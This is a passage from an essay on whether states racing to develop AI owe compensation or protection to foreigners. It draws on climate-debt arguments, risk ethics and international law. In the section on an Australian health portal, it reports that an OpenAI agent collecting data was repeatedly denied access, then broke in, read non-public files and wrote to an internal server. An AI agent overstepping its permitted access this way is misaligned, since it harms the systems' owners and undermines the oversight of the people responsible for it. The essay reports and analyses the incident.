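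### Do foreigners' own gains cancel the wrong?

A racing state could say that foreigners benefit too, from better software and perhaps better medicine. Barry and Wiens deny that a victim's good luck is enough to cancel a beneficiary's duty. If the theft of John's car happened to lead him to someone who changed his life for the better, Susan, who now has the car, would still have to return it. But foreigners' gains from AI differ from John's good luck because they come from the same technology that endangers foreigners, and firms intend to provide them.

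A closer comparison is a mining company that blasts rock beside a village without asking the villagers, and also builds them a clinic. The clinic benefits the villagers, so it would be odd to ignore it in judging how badly the company has treated them. But it isn't compensation for the danger unless the villagers accepted it as such.

Many foreigners also pay for their AI services. If a Ghanaian pays $240 a year for a service worth $500 to her, she gains $260, and the company has already been paid. Shue made a similar point about the goods that poor countries received from industrialisation. She gains more from a free model that anyone can download, but publishing it may also increase the danger.

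How much she gains from racing also depends on what we compare her position with. Butt points out that badly exploited workers may be better off than if they had no job, yet it would be strange to call them beneficiaries of the exploitation. He compares their position with what they would have had if everyone had dealt with them justly and with their consent. By that standard, the Ghanaian gains from racing only the benefit of having the service now instead of a little later, after a more careful start.

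If racing brings her the service two years early, she gains $520. At the $10 million value of a life used earlier, that would offset a chance of death of about 0.005%, or one in 19,000. Most estimates of AI risk are hundreds of times higher, though they include risk that would exist without racing. Cheap software is therefore unlikely to outweigh the risk, but medicine might. If racing cut her chance of dying young by two percentage points and added one point of catastrophic risk, she would be safer overall, and it would be hard to say that the race had harmed her.

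She could still object that nobody asked her. If a friend secretly bet your savings, won and gave you the winnings, you could keep the money and still be angry. Buying an AI service isn't consent either, because she would face the same danger if she didn't buy it. Her government could consent more meaningfully by accepting a limited risk in return for medicines and protection, provided it represented her and was free to refuse.

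The people who gain from AI are not always the people who need compensation. Around two billion people have no internet access (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*). A catastrophe could kill them as easily as anyone else, but a chatbot is of little direct use to them. A banker's gain in Nairobi does nothing for a herder in northern Kenya, so a racing state can't use a country's total gains to show that it has compensated everyone there.

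### Do foreigners have a claim to the benefits anyway?

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. They open with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlen family of London devised forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but kept them secret for generations to protect the family business. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free.

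They give five grounds for their claim:

1. Some people cannot secure basic rights, such as health and education, without the technology.
2. Developers can do enormous good at a cost that is small compared with the benefit.
3. People do not choose where they are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country.
4. Inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have accumulated.
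5. The global economy has unjust rules, and sharing technology can help to make up for them.

Each argument has limits. The argument from rights no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, and developers may dispute that the cost of sharing is small. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good don't usually have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI firms are not passive, because they use public knowledge on an industrial scale to train their systems. They accept that developers may deserve more than other people, but not that developers may keep all the benefits.

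None of the five grounds depends on AI being dangerous. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim to benefit from any claim to a say over the technology or to protection from its risks. They mention payment for imposed risk only in a list of further arguments that they do not develop.

If they are right, sharing the benefits does not compensate anyone for the danger. Suppose a neighbour owes you $100 and then wrecks your $100 bicycle. If he gives you $100, he still owes you another $100. Likewise, a racing state that supplied Ghana with cheap AI would be giving Ghanaians something they already had a claim to, and would still owe them compensation for the risk.

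Sharing could count as compensation to the extent that it exceeds what foreigners can already claim. In the earlier example, suppose that the third state has a claim to benefits worth 5 regardless of the danger, and that the racing state gives it 12. At most 7 could count as compensation for a danger as bad as losing 30. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not say how much each person should get, and they allow that ordinary sales may be enough where prices don't keep people out. A racing state could therefore argue that it owes little beyond market access, and that anything more generous is compensation.

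Money and medicine are still poor compensation for a danger that remains. The 60 units of protection would do more for the third state than a gift of 12. The way a state shares the benefits can also add to the danger. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers may have to restrict knowledge that others could misuse, and can share the benefits through services instead. For example, the Ghanaian clinic could send its X-rays to be read by a system that stays on the developer's computers, so that nobody else gets the model.

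## Can a state owe a debt for risks it has already imposed?

Protection guards people against future dangers, but a Ghanaian might also ask what a state in the AI race owes her for the years in which it has already endangered her. Tuvaluans can ask a similar question about past emissions, and many poor countries answer that heavy emitters are in debt to them.

### Where the idea of climate debt came from

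Campaign groups began to speak of *climate debt* in the 1990s, and the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, took up the idea at a summit in Havana in 2000. Many of those countries owed large sums to foreign lenders. The campaigners argued that rich countries owed a debt too, for their use of the atmosphere.

Bolivia brought the claim to the 2009 United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen. Its submission to the negotiations, *Commitments for Annex I Parties under paragraph 1(b)(i)*, divided climate debt into two parts. *Emissions debt* is what rich countries owe for using more than their share of the Earth's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, which leaves poorer countries less room to burn fuel as they develop. *Adaptation debt* is what rich countries owe for the damage, such as floods, failed harvests and the cost of coping with them. A country can have one claim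 without the other. For example, a country that has emitted little but gained from warmer weather could claim only the emissions debt.

Bolivia wanted rich countries to repay the emissions debt mainly by cutting their own emissions as deeply as technology allowed, and the rest by providing money and technology. It insisted it was not asking for handouts. At the summit, Bolivia (2009) also proposed that rich countries provide at least 3% of their national income in finance, partly to repay the adaptation debt. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, rejected any talk of debt or reparations, and pointed out that for most of the industrial age people had not known that emissions warmed the planet. Bolivia and Tuvalu were among the countries that refused to adopt the summit's final accord.

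### How to calculate the debt

Suppose the world can emit 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming becomes too dangerous, and that everyone has an equal claim to this budget. A state with 5% of the world's people has a fair share of 50 billion tonnes, but it uses 25% of the budget, or 250 billion. Its debt is

*D* = (*E* − *n* × *B*) × *c*

where *E* is what the state emits, *n* is its share of the world's people, *B* is the budget and *c* is the price of a tonne. The excess is 200 billion tonnes, so at $100 a tonne the state owes $20 trillion.

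The money would go to countries that use less than their share. If this state is the only one over its share and the world uses the whole budget, the other countries' unused shares also add up to 200 billion tonnes. A country with 10% of the people and 2% of the emissions has left 80 billion tonnes unused, so it could claim 40% of the payment, or $8 trillion.

Bolivia's *The Development of the Climate Justice Entity and Its Mechanisms* (2012) calculates a debt for past emissions. Rich countries emitted 878 billion of the 1,214 billion tonnes released worldwide between 1850 and 2008. They had about a quarter of the world's people, so their fair share was 310 billion tonnes and their excess was 568 billion. At $100 a tonne, the debt would be about $57 trillion.

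People dispute both the equal shares and the price. Bolivia argued that equal shares still favour rich countries, because their better technology lets them get more out of each tonne. Others object that equality is the wrong standard for emissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* points out that people do not want emissions for their own sake, and that most theories of justice are about sharing a whole package of goods. On that view, dividing the atmosphere equally while ignoring how much land or money each country has is odd.

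The best-known recent estimate is in Fanning and Hickel's *Compensation for atmospheric appropriation* (2023). They gave each of 168 countries a share of the carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming, in proportion to its average population. They counted emissions from 1960 and assumed that every country would cut its emissions almost to zero by 2050. For 1970 onward, they assigned emissions to the countries that consumed the goods. They then spread each country's excess evenly over 2020 to 2050 and priced each year's portion at that year's cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions, which rises from $198 in 2030 to $547 in 2050.

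The total compensation came to $192 trillion, ranging from $141 trillion to $298 trillion depending on the carbon price. The United States would owe $80 trillion of this, equivalent to about 15% of its 2018 output every year. India could claim $57 trillion and sub-Saharan Africa $45 trillion. The total depends heavily on the year from which emissions are counted.

| Emissions counted from | Reason for the date | Total debt by 2050 |
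|---|---|---|
| 1850 | A common early starting point | $238 trillion |
| 1960 | Scientists already understood the effect of fossil fuels | $192 trillion |
| 1992 | Governments adopted the UN climate convention | $109 trillion |

Fanning and Hickel call their figures rough first approximations and consider it highly unlikely that all countries will reach net zero by 2050. The figures also cover only the emissions debt, because they price the share of the carbon budget that some countries took from others, not the damage that emissions cause.

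*Settling the Climate Debt* (Clements, Gupta and Liu, 2023) estimates the damage from carbon dioxide emitted by 131 countries between 1959 and 2018 at $59 trillion, and projects another $80 trillion by 2035. It counts the damage from every tonne as debt, so even a country that stays within its fair share of emissions accumulates one.

### Shue's principle and three objections

Ten years before Copenhagen, Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* gave a moral argument for making rich countries pay. Shue begins with the rule that children should clean up their own mess, which discourages messes that are not worth the trouble and is fair to whoever would otherwise have to clean up. From this he derives a principle of equity that if one party has taken an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others may demand that it carry extra burdens in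 future, at least as large as that advantage.

The claim that a state owes a debt for risks it has already imposed goes further than the polluter-pays principle adopted in 1974 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That principle requires only that prices include the cost of future pollution.

One objection is that poor countries also gained from industrialisation, for example through medicines they could not have developed so soon. Shue replies that rich countries mostly charged for these benefits, and that poor countries went into debt partly to pay for them. This does not fully answer the objection, since buyers can gain a great deal from what they pay for, and some benefits, such as the eradication of smallpox, reached people who paid nothing. But he also argues that the rich countries gained far more, while everyone suffered the damage.

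Another objection is that nobody meant to damage the atmosphere. Shue answers that this confuses punishment with responsibility. It would be unfair to punish the owners of early coal-burning factories by charging them double or triple damages, but fair to hold them responsible for the damage they did. Someone who breaks something and expects another person to clean it up is treating that person as a servant.

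The last objection is that Europeans alive today should not have to pay for what their great-grandparents did. Shue replies that rich countries kept emitting long after they knew the danger. He also compares a child born in Belgium in 1975 with one born in Bangladesh that year. The Belgian child probably had better medical care, food and schooling, largely because earlier Belgians had industrialised. Public debt is similar. A Belgian born in 2005 pays taxes that cover interest on bonds the government sold before she was born, and nobody thinks this makes her guilty.

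### Were past emitters excusably ignorant?

*Excusable ignorance* means not knowing, through no fault of one's own, that one's conduct was harmful. Caney thinks it extremely harsh to make excusably ignorant people pay for something they could not have anticipated. Another philosopher, Rudolf Schüssler, compares it to holding a whole clan liable for what one member did. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, cites both, along with a wide range of dates after which ignorance might no longer have been an excuse. One is 1896, when the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published a paper on carbon dioxide and temperature, but many people choose 1990, when the IPCC issued its first report.

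The choice of start date affects the size of the debt more than its existence. Starting in 1992 instead of 1850 cuts Fanning and Hickel's total by a little over half, but still leaves more than $100 trillion. The philosopher Axel Gosseries opposes basing climate duties on past emissions, but he accepts in *Past Emissions and Distributive Climate Duties* (2024) that ignorance cannot be the main objection, because it does not excuse emissions after 1990.

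Butt describes three ways to answer the excuse of ignorance, even for the earlier period. Alexa Zellentin argues that people in the industrial revolution had some signs that they were starting something they could neither control nor foresee. She also argues, much as Shue does, that people can have a duty to repair damage they are not to blame for. Butt defends a third answer, that the emitters would have carried on even if they had known.

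Suppose a factory owner dumps waste into a river, honestly believing it is harmless, but his letters show that he told his manager to continue even if it poisoned the fishermen downstream. His ignorance would hardly excuse him from paying, since he would have dumped the waste anyway. *Duties of Corrective Justice and Historical Emissions* (Bowman 2024) applies similar reasoning to some past emissions and concludes that the emitters probably owe something for them.

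Nobody has such letters from past governments. Butt says our view of what they would have done must seem overwhelmingly likely, but need not be certain. The evidence is fairly good. Victorian governments tolerated smoke that was visibly killing people in their own cities, so they would hardly have closed the mills to protect foreigners who were not yet born. Butt also expects readers to dislike being blamed for what they would have done. He replies that the question is who should repair the damage, and a person can have that duty without deserving blame.

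Poverty may be a better excuse than ignorance for some early emissions. If poor Indians should not have to pay for the coal they need to escape poverty, the same seems true of British mill workers in 1850. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility without settling it. At most, the excuse covers emissions from when today's rich countries were poor.

### People who would not otherwise exist

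Caney's point that nobody alive today would have been born without the industrial revolution also complicates the claims of climate change victims. A fisherman born in Bangladesh in 1990 might say that two centuries of emissions have made his life worse. But if his life is worth living and he would not exist without industrialisation, it is hard to see how industrialisation made him worse off. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

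Corvino (2025), in *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics*, discusses the threshold view of harm, on which an act harms someone if it pushes her below a decent standard of living, even if she would not have existed without it. In his example, a driver runs over a woman on her way home and leaves her disabled. A murderer was waiting at her house, and the police arrest him while she is in hospital. The driver accidentally saved her life, but he still wronged her. The case shows that leaving someone better off does not excuse injuring her. But the woman existed before the accident, so it is less clear whether the same holds for an act that someone's existence depends on.

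The philosopher Lukas Tank avoids the problem by pointing to people who are already alive. Future emissions will harm them, whoever is born later. Corvino accepts this as a reason to cut emissions, but he thinks it does not justify compensation for past ones. About a third of fossil fuel and industrial emissions date from before 1980, and more than 70% of the people now alive were conceived after that. If those emissions did not harm them, early emitters owe them no compensation, and whoever is rich now should pay to deal with the damage.

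Page replies to Caney that states do not depend on which particular people are born. This applies to creditors as well as debtors. Tuvalu would probably exist today without the industrial revolution, though with different people in it, so as a community it can claim that emissions have made it worse off.

### What would an AI debt consist of?

Few if any writers have worked out what a state in an AI race would owe for the risks it has already imposed, so the rest of this section extends the climate arguments to AI.

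The main obstacle to claiming such a debt for AI racing is that past risks don't accumulate as carbon dioxide does. In the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*, researchers compare past emissions to unpaid rubbish bills that accrue interest. They calculate that if a tonne of carbon dioxide is removed after 25 years, half of its expected damage has already happened. But a risk either leads to harm or passes. If a laboratory ran a reckless experiment in 2025 and nothing escaped, that experiment endangers nobody in 2027.

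There are partial exceptions. A dangerous model that a firm has published stays in circulation, and rivals keep the methods they learned from it. A state that allowed this is still endangering people, who can demand protection now without a theory of debt. A debt for the past would have to be something else, such as compensation for having been endangered, for an unfair head start, or for harm already done.

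### Compensation for having been endangered

Suppose that racing exposed everyone to a 1% chance of death over the past few years, and nothing happened. By the method used earlier, the risk to foreigners would be valued at $786 trillion, about seven years of world output. Nobody could pay this, and probably nobody should, since no one died.

Philosophers disagree about whether a *pure risk*, one that never turns into harm, is itself a harm. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is risk a harm?* that it is. Her view is appealing because a lottery ticket is worth something before the draw, and if a chance of winning is a benefit, a chance of dying should be a loss. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version on which exposure to a risk can harm people who do not want to run it. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that intentionally imposing risks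 on people who have not consented can deny their moral status, which sets back their interest in dignity.

But a danger that has passed seems to leave nobody worse off, just as a losing lottery ticket is worth nothing after the draw. It is also hard to say when the harm would begin. Suppose a machine draws numbered balls and will shoot a man on a park bench if it draws number 13. It draws number 8, and he never notices. Zhou concedes that most people in this debate deny that exposure to risk is harm. Bowen (2022), in *But You Could Have Hurt Me!*, concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases. So if it is wrong to endanger people, the reason must be something other than harm.

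Knowing about a risk can harm people, who may lose sleep, spend money on locks or move house. But if a racing state owed compensation only for these harms, it would owe something to a Ghanaian who lies awake worrying about AI and nothing to her neighbour who has never heard of it. It could also reduce its debt by keeping the danger secret.

Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, challenge the rule that a person cannot sue for negligence merely because somebody exposed her to a risk, however unreasonable. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, they think harm should be a condition for compensation but not for bringing a claim. A court could then find that someone had wronged people by endangering them, but award no money.

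The philosopher David McCarthy goes further and suggests that people should be liable for imposing risks, a view Handfield and Pisciotta defend in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* Driving shows its appeal. If a thousand drivers each take a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 million of damage, they could each pay $1,000 into a fund, which would cover the one accident they should expect. This also treats equally reckless drivers alike, whether or not they were lucky. But such a fund relies on many small, independent risks. If someone took a single gamble on everyone's life, there would be no victims to compensate if it went well, and nobody would be left to receive compensation if it went badly.

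If Häggström's taxi driver had jumped the drawbridge without asking his passengers and landed safely, they would hardly ask for 1% of the value of their lives. They might want an apology and their fare back, and they would want someone to stop him driving. Similarly, a state that raced and was lucky might owe foreigners an honest account of how close the danger came, and safeguards to stop it happening again.

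### An unfair head start

Shue measures what an offender owes by the unfair advantage it took. So even if a risk passes and leaves nobody worse off, the racing state may have gained something it should not keep. If a firm earned more by racing than it would have at a careful pace, the debt on Shue's measure would be the difference, provided that endangering people counts as imposing a cost on them.

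A haulage company that skips its brake checks gains in the same way. Even if no accident happens, it saves money, undercuts careful competitors and may win their customers. It seems fair to make it give up the gain. The careful competitors have the clearest complaint, because they lost business. Their counterparts in the AI race would be firms or states that took more care and fell behind. Ghana had no leading laboratory to hold back, so its complaint would be about the danger rather than a lost position.

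For carbon emissions, Fanning and Hickel offer some evidence that the head start was real. They find that how much of its fair share of the atmosphere each country had used explains nearly 70% of the differences in cumulative national income per head since 1960. But this is a correlation, and rich countries also emit more because they are rich. Russia and several other formerly communist countries emitted far more than their shares without getting nearly as rich as the United States. Nobody has comparable data for AI.

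The larger problem is that AI does not use up a shared resource as emissions do. Each tonne of carbon an American emits leaves less for an Indian to emit, whereas an American discovery in AI makes it easier for an Indian firm to build a good model. So being ahead in AI does not by itself create the kind of debt that emissions do.

That could change if governments decided that the world should accept only a certain amount of further risk from AI, and froze development. The leading states would keep what they had gained by taking risks earlier, while other states would have to give up the same chance. This would be close to Bolivia's complaint. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial precedent, because most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith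 about disarmament.

But the leading states could not repay this debt in kind, the way Bolivia wanted climate debt repaid. They can give India more room to emit by emitting less themselves, but letting India build dangerous AI systems would endanger everyone, including Indians. They would have to offer money or access to safe AI services instead.

### Harm already done

The idea of debt is much simpler when racing has already hurt somebody. If an American firm's AI agents broke into the computers of a hospital in Accra, the hospital could claim the cost of repairs and of any treatment it had to cancel, without proving that pure risk is a harm. Shue's principle would apply directly, even though nobody meant the damage. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that such cases are possible.

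The debt that states owe so far for AI racing is probably small compared with the trillions of dollars of climate damage. It is also hard to say how much of any harm is due to racing, because AI systems can also fail in countries that are not racing. Workers who have lost their jobs to foreign AI have been harmed too, but if ordinary competition does not wrong them, they may deserve help without being owed a debt. Emissions from the power stations that supply data centres do create a debt, but it is already part of the climate debt and should not be counted twice.

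### Debtors who know, and creditors who may not survive

Most objections to historical climate debt are weaker when applied to AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Butt has to guess what the Victorians would have done if they had known about the danger of their emissions. No such guess is needed for AI, because developers and governments have continued despite the warning.

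A warning is not proof, and an official could sincerely think that the danger is a fantasy, as some researchers do. But ignorance excuses only those who are not at fault for it, so a government whose own leading firms say that their product might kill everyone has a duty to investigate before dismissing the danger.

The choice of starting date also matters less for an AI debt than for a climate debt. At the growth rate Stanford HAI reports, well over nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity has been added since 2022. Computing capacity is only a rough guide to risk, but excluding everything before 2023 would probably remove little of an AI debt, whereas excluding emissions before 1992 halves the climate debt.

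The AI race is so recent that most people on both sides of the debt were alive before it began, so the death of the debtors and the non-identity problem are hardly difficulties yet. Both would become difficulties if the debt went unsettled for a century.

But a government that worried only about the debt would take more care to prevent a limited disaster than to prevent one that killed everyone, which would leave nobody to compensate. If a limited disaster killed a million foreigners, their families and governments could demand compensation, and at $10 million a life the racing state would owe $10 trillion.

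## What could foreigners claim, in law and in practice?

No court could easily make the racing state pay that $10 trillion. A state can usually take another to court only if both have accepted the court's authority, and no court has officers who could collect the money from Washington or Beijing. But states do have legal duties about the dangers they send abroad. Goodin treated such rules as evidence of what people think is right, but a Ghanaian would also want to know what she could get by invoking them.

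### From a smelter to the atmosphere

In the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. The farmers had little hope of suing in British Columbia, because its courts did not hear claims about damage to foreign land, so the US government took up their case. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to the start of 1932 and to let three arbitrators settle the rest. In 1938 they awarded another $78,000. In 1941 they held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. They also limited how much sulphur the smelter could release, depending on the weather.

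The no-harm rule grew largely out of the Trail Smelter arbitration, which was an easy case because the damage came from a single smelter and Canada had accepted liability before the arbitrators began work.

In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, applied a similar idea to a dispute unrelated to pollution. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. The judges held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though they did not find that it had laid them.

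In 2001 the International Law Commission completed a set of articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, separate from its articles on state responsibility of the same year. The articles on prevention require a government to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to reduce the risk. Before it approves a hazardous activity, it must assess the danger to other countries, notify those likely to be harmed, give them up to six months to reply, and consult them if they ask. Those countries have no veto, but the government must take their interests into account if it goes ahead. The UN General Assembly has never turned the articles into a treaty, but parts of them restate customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as binding.

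Climate change reached the ICJ through a campaign that law students in the Pacific islands started and the government of Vanuatu took up. Ninety-six states took part in the hearings, and on 23 July 2025 the judges gave a unanimous opinion that customary law obliges every state to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it belongs to the climate treaties. The standard is strict, but it depends on what a state can do, so a rich country has to do more than a poor one. A state may commit a legal wrong by taking too little care, for example by failing to regulate private companies or by subsidising fossil fuels, but emitting carbon is not in itself the wrong.

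The judges accepted that it is difficult to tell whose carbon caused which flood, as heavy emitters had long been able to argue, but they did not accept that this rules out a claim. An injured state may pursue one emitter without pursuing them all, but it has to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between that emitter's breach and its own loss. This involves asking whether climate change caused the flood or drought, and then how much of the damage one can attribute to that emitter. The judges left both questions to the evidence in each case.

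A state that has broken its duty must stop the breach, and it may have to guarantee that it will not repeat it. If the injured state proves that the breach caused its harm, it can also claim full reparation, which may mean restoring what it lost, paying money or making a formal apology. The judges did not find any particular state responsible or set an amount of compensation.

The opinion is advisory, so it binds nobody, although legal scholars expect courts to rely on it. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, but leaving does not release the country from customary law. When Vanuatu sought a General Assembly resolution to put the opinion into practice, the United States urged other governments to oppose it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general authority to hear claims against it, so Tuvalu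 cannot simply sue the two largest emitters there.

### Does the no-harm rule cover AI?

No international court has decided this, so applying the rule to AI means extending it. Although the 2001 articles were written with dams and chemical plants in mind, they fit an AI catastrophe better than one might expect. They cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment, and they apply whether or not the two countries share a border. They also cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. To escape them, a government would therefore have to deny that there was any real risk of an AI catastrophe, not merely say that one was unlikely.

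The articles apply only to harm that comes from an activity's physical consequences. The commission added this condition to exclude the effects of economic policy, so the Philippine call-centre workers would have no claim. Harm from a virus designed with AI would meet the condition, and so probably would a power cut that killed hospital patients. Damage that stays inside a computer is harder to classify. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

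Even where the rule applies, it requires a state to take care, not to prevent all harm. A government that required independent tests and secure storage of dangerous models could argue that it had done its duty, even if a disaster followed. A government that had encouraged its firms and accepted their promises would find that harder to argue. The outcome would depend largely on how much care counts as enough when experts disagree about the danger.

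### Can precaution create a duty to regulate?

Three law professors in Hong Kong, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They find that existing AI laws do not address this risk. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to switch certain systems off safely but does not deal with extinction directly. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not either.

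*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* begins with the precautionary principle as governments stated it in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The paper argues that the principle now extends beyond the environment, because states have written it into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and into the trade rules on food safety. It then argues that the right to life obliges states to protect people actively, and that precaution requires them to do so before anyone has proved the danger.

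A claimant would first face the scientific dispute over AI's risks. Druzin and his co-authors distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that they accept as possible but cannot quantify, and threats whose existence they dispute. They put extinction by AI among the disputed threats. The Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, dismissed a Californian AI safety bill as "speculative fiction" about machines running amok, and the state's governor vetoed the bill in 2024. A claim could still succeed despite the disagreement. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, judges of an international tribunal said that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, even where the evidence is insufficient. A claimant against a racing state would therefore have to show that the indications are plausible, and warnings from the AI firms themselves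 would help.

Lawyers also dispute whether the precautionary principle applies beyond the environment. Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that general international law confines it to environmental matters. Judges at the World Trade Organization said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle still awaited an authoritative formulation. Druzin and his co-authors report these objections and answer that states have since accepted the principle on a wide range of subjects. Their answer is reasonable, but a treaty that allows a country to ban a suspect chemical before anyone has proved it harmful only permits action, and it is a larger step to say that every country must act. The Rio wording also covers only cost-effective measures, so a government could reply that slowing AI would cost too much.

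A foreigner who relied on the right to life would face a further problem, because a state usually owes human rights duties only to people in its territory or under its control. The Urgenda case, for example, concerned the Dutch state's duties to people in the Netherlands. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a climate case that six young Portuguese brought against 32 countries other than their own, because they were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broader view in 2017. The UN committee that monitors the main treaty on civil rights also holds that states must control activities at home that have a direct and foreseeable effect on lives abroad. The United States has long denied that the treaty applies to people outside its territory.

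The precautionary principle is even less useful for claiming compensation. It can justify acting without proof of danger, but an injured state must still prove who caused its loss.

### The break-in at an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting public health data entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, the portal repeatedly denied the agent access before it found a way in, and it could then read non-public files and write data to an internal server. Investigators have so far found no sign that it took personal information.

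OpenAI noticed the break-in in August and told the Australian government in September, by an email to a public inbox. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed before a parliamentary committee that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations around the world about similar incidents. So the proof of who had done it, usually the hardest part of a claim, came from the company responsible, and a less forthcoming firm could have withheld it.

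Australia had very little recourse. Its federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It also says the AI agent broke no current law, but Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, says this is unclear. Hacking laws were mainly written for people who intend to break in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

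A claim against the United States would have been weaker. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the incident as minor in terms of personal privacy, so Australia could hardly call the harm significant. Australia would also have had to show that Washington took too little care in overseeing a private company, and it had no court in which to bring the claim. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Australia received an apology.

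The incident did lead to changes in Australian policy. A rapid government review made 18 recommendations, which the government accepted on 10 November without publishing the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists several of them. The review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, look for ways to protect companies that report near misses, and consider a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

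Albanese promised a safety regulator that could impose penalties. Companies would have to secure their models at every stage, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. The government expects to bring its AI bill to parliament in early 2027, so none of this is law yet.

The parliamentary committee, which members of both main parties support, wanted to go further. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies in an October letter. It also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

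These rules depend on companies wanting something from Australia. A firm that hopes to sell products or build data centres there has a reason to comply, and safer models would protect people elsewhere too. But an agent can break into an Australian website from a data centre in Texas whether or not its maker does business in Australia. Ghana has less to bargain with, so although its parliament could also invite Kwon to a hearing, he would have less reason to come.

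### What paying afterwards has achieved

Poor countries have spent decades asking for money for *loss and damage*, the climate harm that they can no longer prevent by cutting emissions or adapting. Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement recognises the problem. But rich countries, most insistently the United States, obtained a clause in the accompanying decision that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation. The ICJ found in 2025 that the climate treaties do not displace the general law of state responsibility. A flooded country can therefore still claim compensation under general law, though not under Article 8.

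In 2022 governments agreed to set up a loss-and-damage fund, to which rich countries contribute voluntarily and without admitting responsibility. By the end of 2025 they had pledged roughly $800 million and paid in only about half. The fund opened its first call for proposals, worth $250 million, at the UN climate conference in Belém that November. A widely cited estimate puts developing countries' losses at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030, and the total pledged would cover about one day of losses at the lower figure.

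For AI, paying afterwards could achieve even less. If people permanently lost control of AI, no payment could restore it, and there might be no government or court left with the power to order one. Even a disaster that killed a million people would call for compensation thousands of times larger than all the pledges to the loss-and-damage fund. A voluntary fund like this would also do little to make anyone more careful, because a state that takes more risk does not contribute more.

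### Could an exposed state act in time?

The ICJ can order a state to stop an activity while a case is going on, if there is a risk of irreparable harm. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked it to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries until it had decided the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and went on testing. In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court dropped the case.

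The Nuclear Tests cases, which Australia and New Zealand brought against France at the International Court of Justice in 1973, are probably the closest precedent for a state objecting to a danger that another state imposes on it. France ignored the court's interim order, but pressure from Pacific countries and public opinion may have helped end the atmospheric tests. Today's exposed states are in a worse position, because France at least accepted the court's general jurisdiction at the time, with reservations.

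Foreigners could make the less ambitious claim that the dangerous state should have asked them first. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty with Argentina by approving two pulp mills without first informing the joint river commission. The court found no proof that the mill in operation had polluted the river, so it let the mill stay open and awarded no money. Argentina won little more than a declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty. Adar and Perry want a similar finding, without damages, for people endangered by someone's negligence.

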